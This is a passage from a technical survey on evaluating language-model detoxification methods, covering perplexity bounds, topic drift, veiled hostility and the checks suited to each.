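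A small rise in average perplexity wouldn't rule out such harm. Welbl and colleagues proved this for output filters. If a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the filtered model gives any text at least $\varepsilon$ times its original probability. For a text of $n$ tokens, the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, therefore rises by at most

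$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

A filter could accept every text that doesn't mention women but only 1% of those that do. On texts of 100 tokens, perplexity would rise by less than 5%, even though texts that mention women would become 100 times rarer relative to the others. The proof of this bound doesn't cover steering, but DAPI's nearly unchanged perplexity on Wikipedia articles is similarly weak evidence that the method doesn't affect minority topics.

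### Repetition, drift and veiled hostility

A toxicity score can also fall because steering damages the text. Saadatinia and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rate both toxicity and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. Difference-of-means steering reduced toxicity the most at strengths where fluency dropped sharply. In one example, a threatening prompt led to a continuation about "two new recruits" and the design of a war. The toxicity rating fell from 2 to 0, but the fluency rating stayed at 0.12, so the steered text was as incoherent as the original.

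A fluent continuation can still be off topic. In another example, the prompt was an angry complaint about someone who kept linking to a website. With CircuitSteer, Gemma continued with a request about public records and six homes for families. Toxicity fell from 2 to 0 and fluency rose from 0.62 to 1.20, although the continuation had little to do with the complaint. Better continuations stayed on topic. For instance, after an insult about a woman, steered Llama criticized her professionalism instead of calling her a thief.

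Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *CMD* that detoxification methods generally pursue safety even when the result no longer fits the context. They instead train a model to detoxify the context first and then continue from the safer version. Xu and colleagues found that more than 80% of crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's. They also found that, with all four methods they tested, continuations strayed further from the prompt when it was in African American English. Welbl and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no loss of consistency with the prompt, so detoxification doesn't inevitably cause this drift.

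These scores have the most trouble with hostility that contains no offensive words. Perspective rates each text without information about who is speaking or what came before. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it systematically misses implicit hate and flags replies that argue against hate. A method can therefore get a good score by making the model hostile in politer words. *CausalDetox* includes prompts based on implicit hate, but scores the output with Detoxify. *Head Pursuit* adds a word-based measure to its classifier, so the result depends less on one scorer, but that measure can't detect polite contempt either.

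The scores are even less reliable for very short continuations. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens often give too little context to judge toxicity, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like a swearword. Perspective and human raters tended to agree more on longer texts.

Each of these problems needs a different check:

| Problem | Useful check | Weakness of the check |
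|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Distinct-n, or unusually low perplexity | Misses varied but meaningless text |
| Incoherence | Human or language-model ratings of fluency | Fluent text can still ignore the prompt |
| Drift from the topic | Ratings of relevance, or similarity to the prompt | Similarity also falls when the model drops only the abuse |
| Veiled hostility | Human raters who see both the prompt and the reply | Raters often disagree |
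| Avoidance of minority groups | Counts of group names, and perplexity on harmless text by and about each group | A small rise in perplexity can hide a large loss |
| Fitting the scorer | A second scorer with different training data | The two may still share blind spots |
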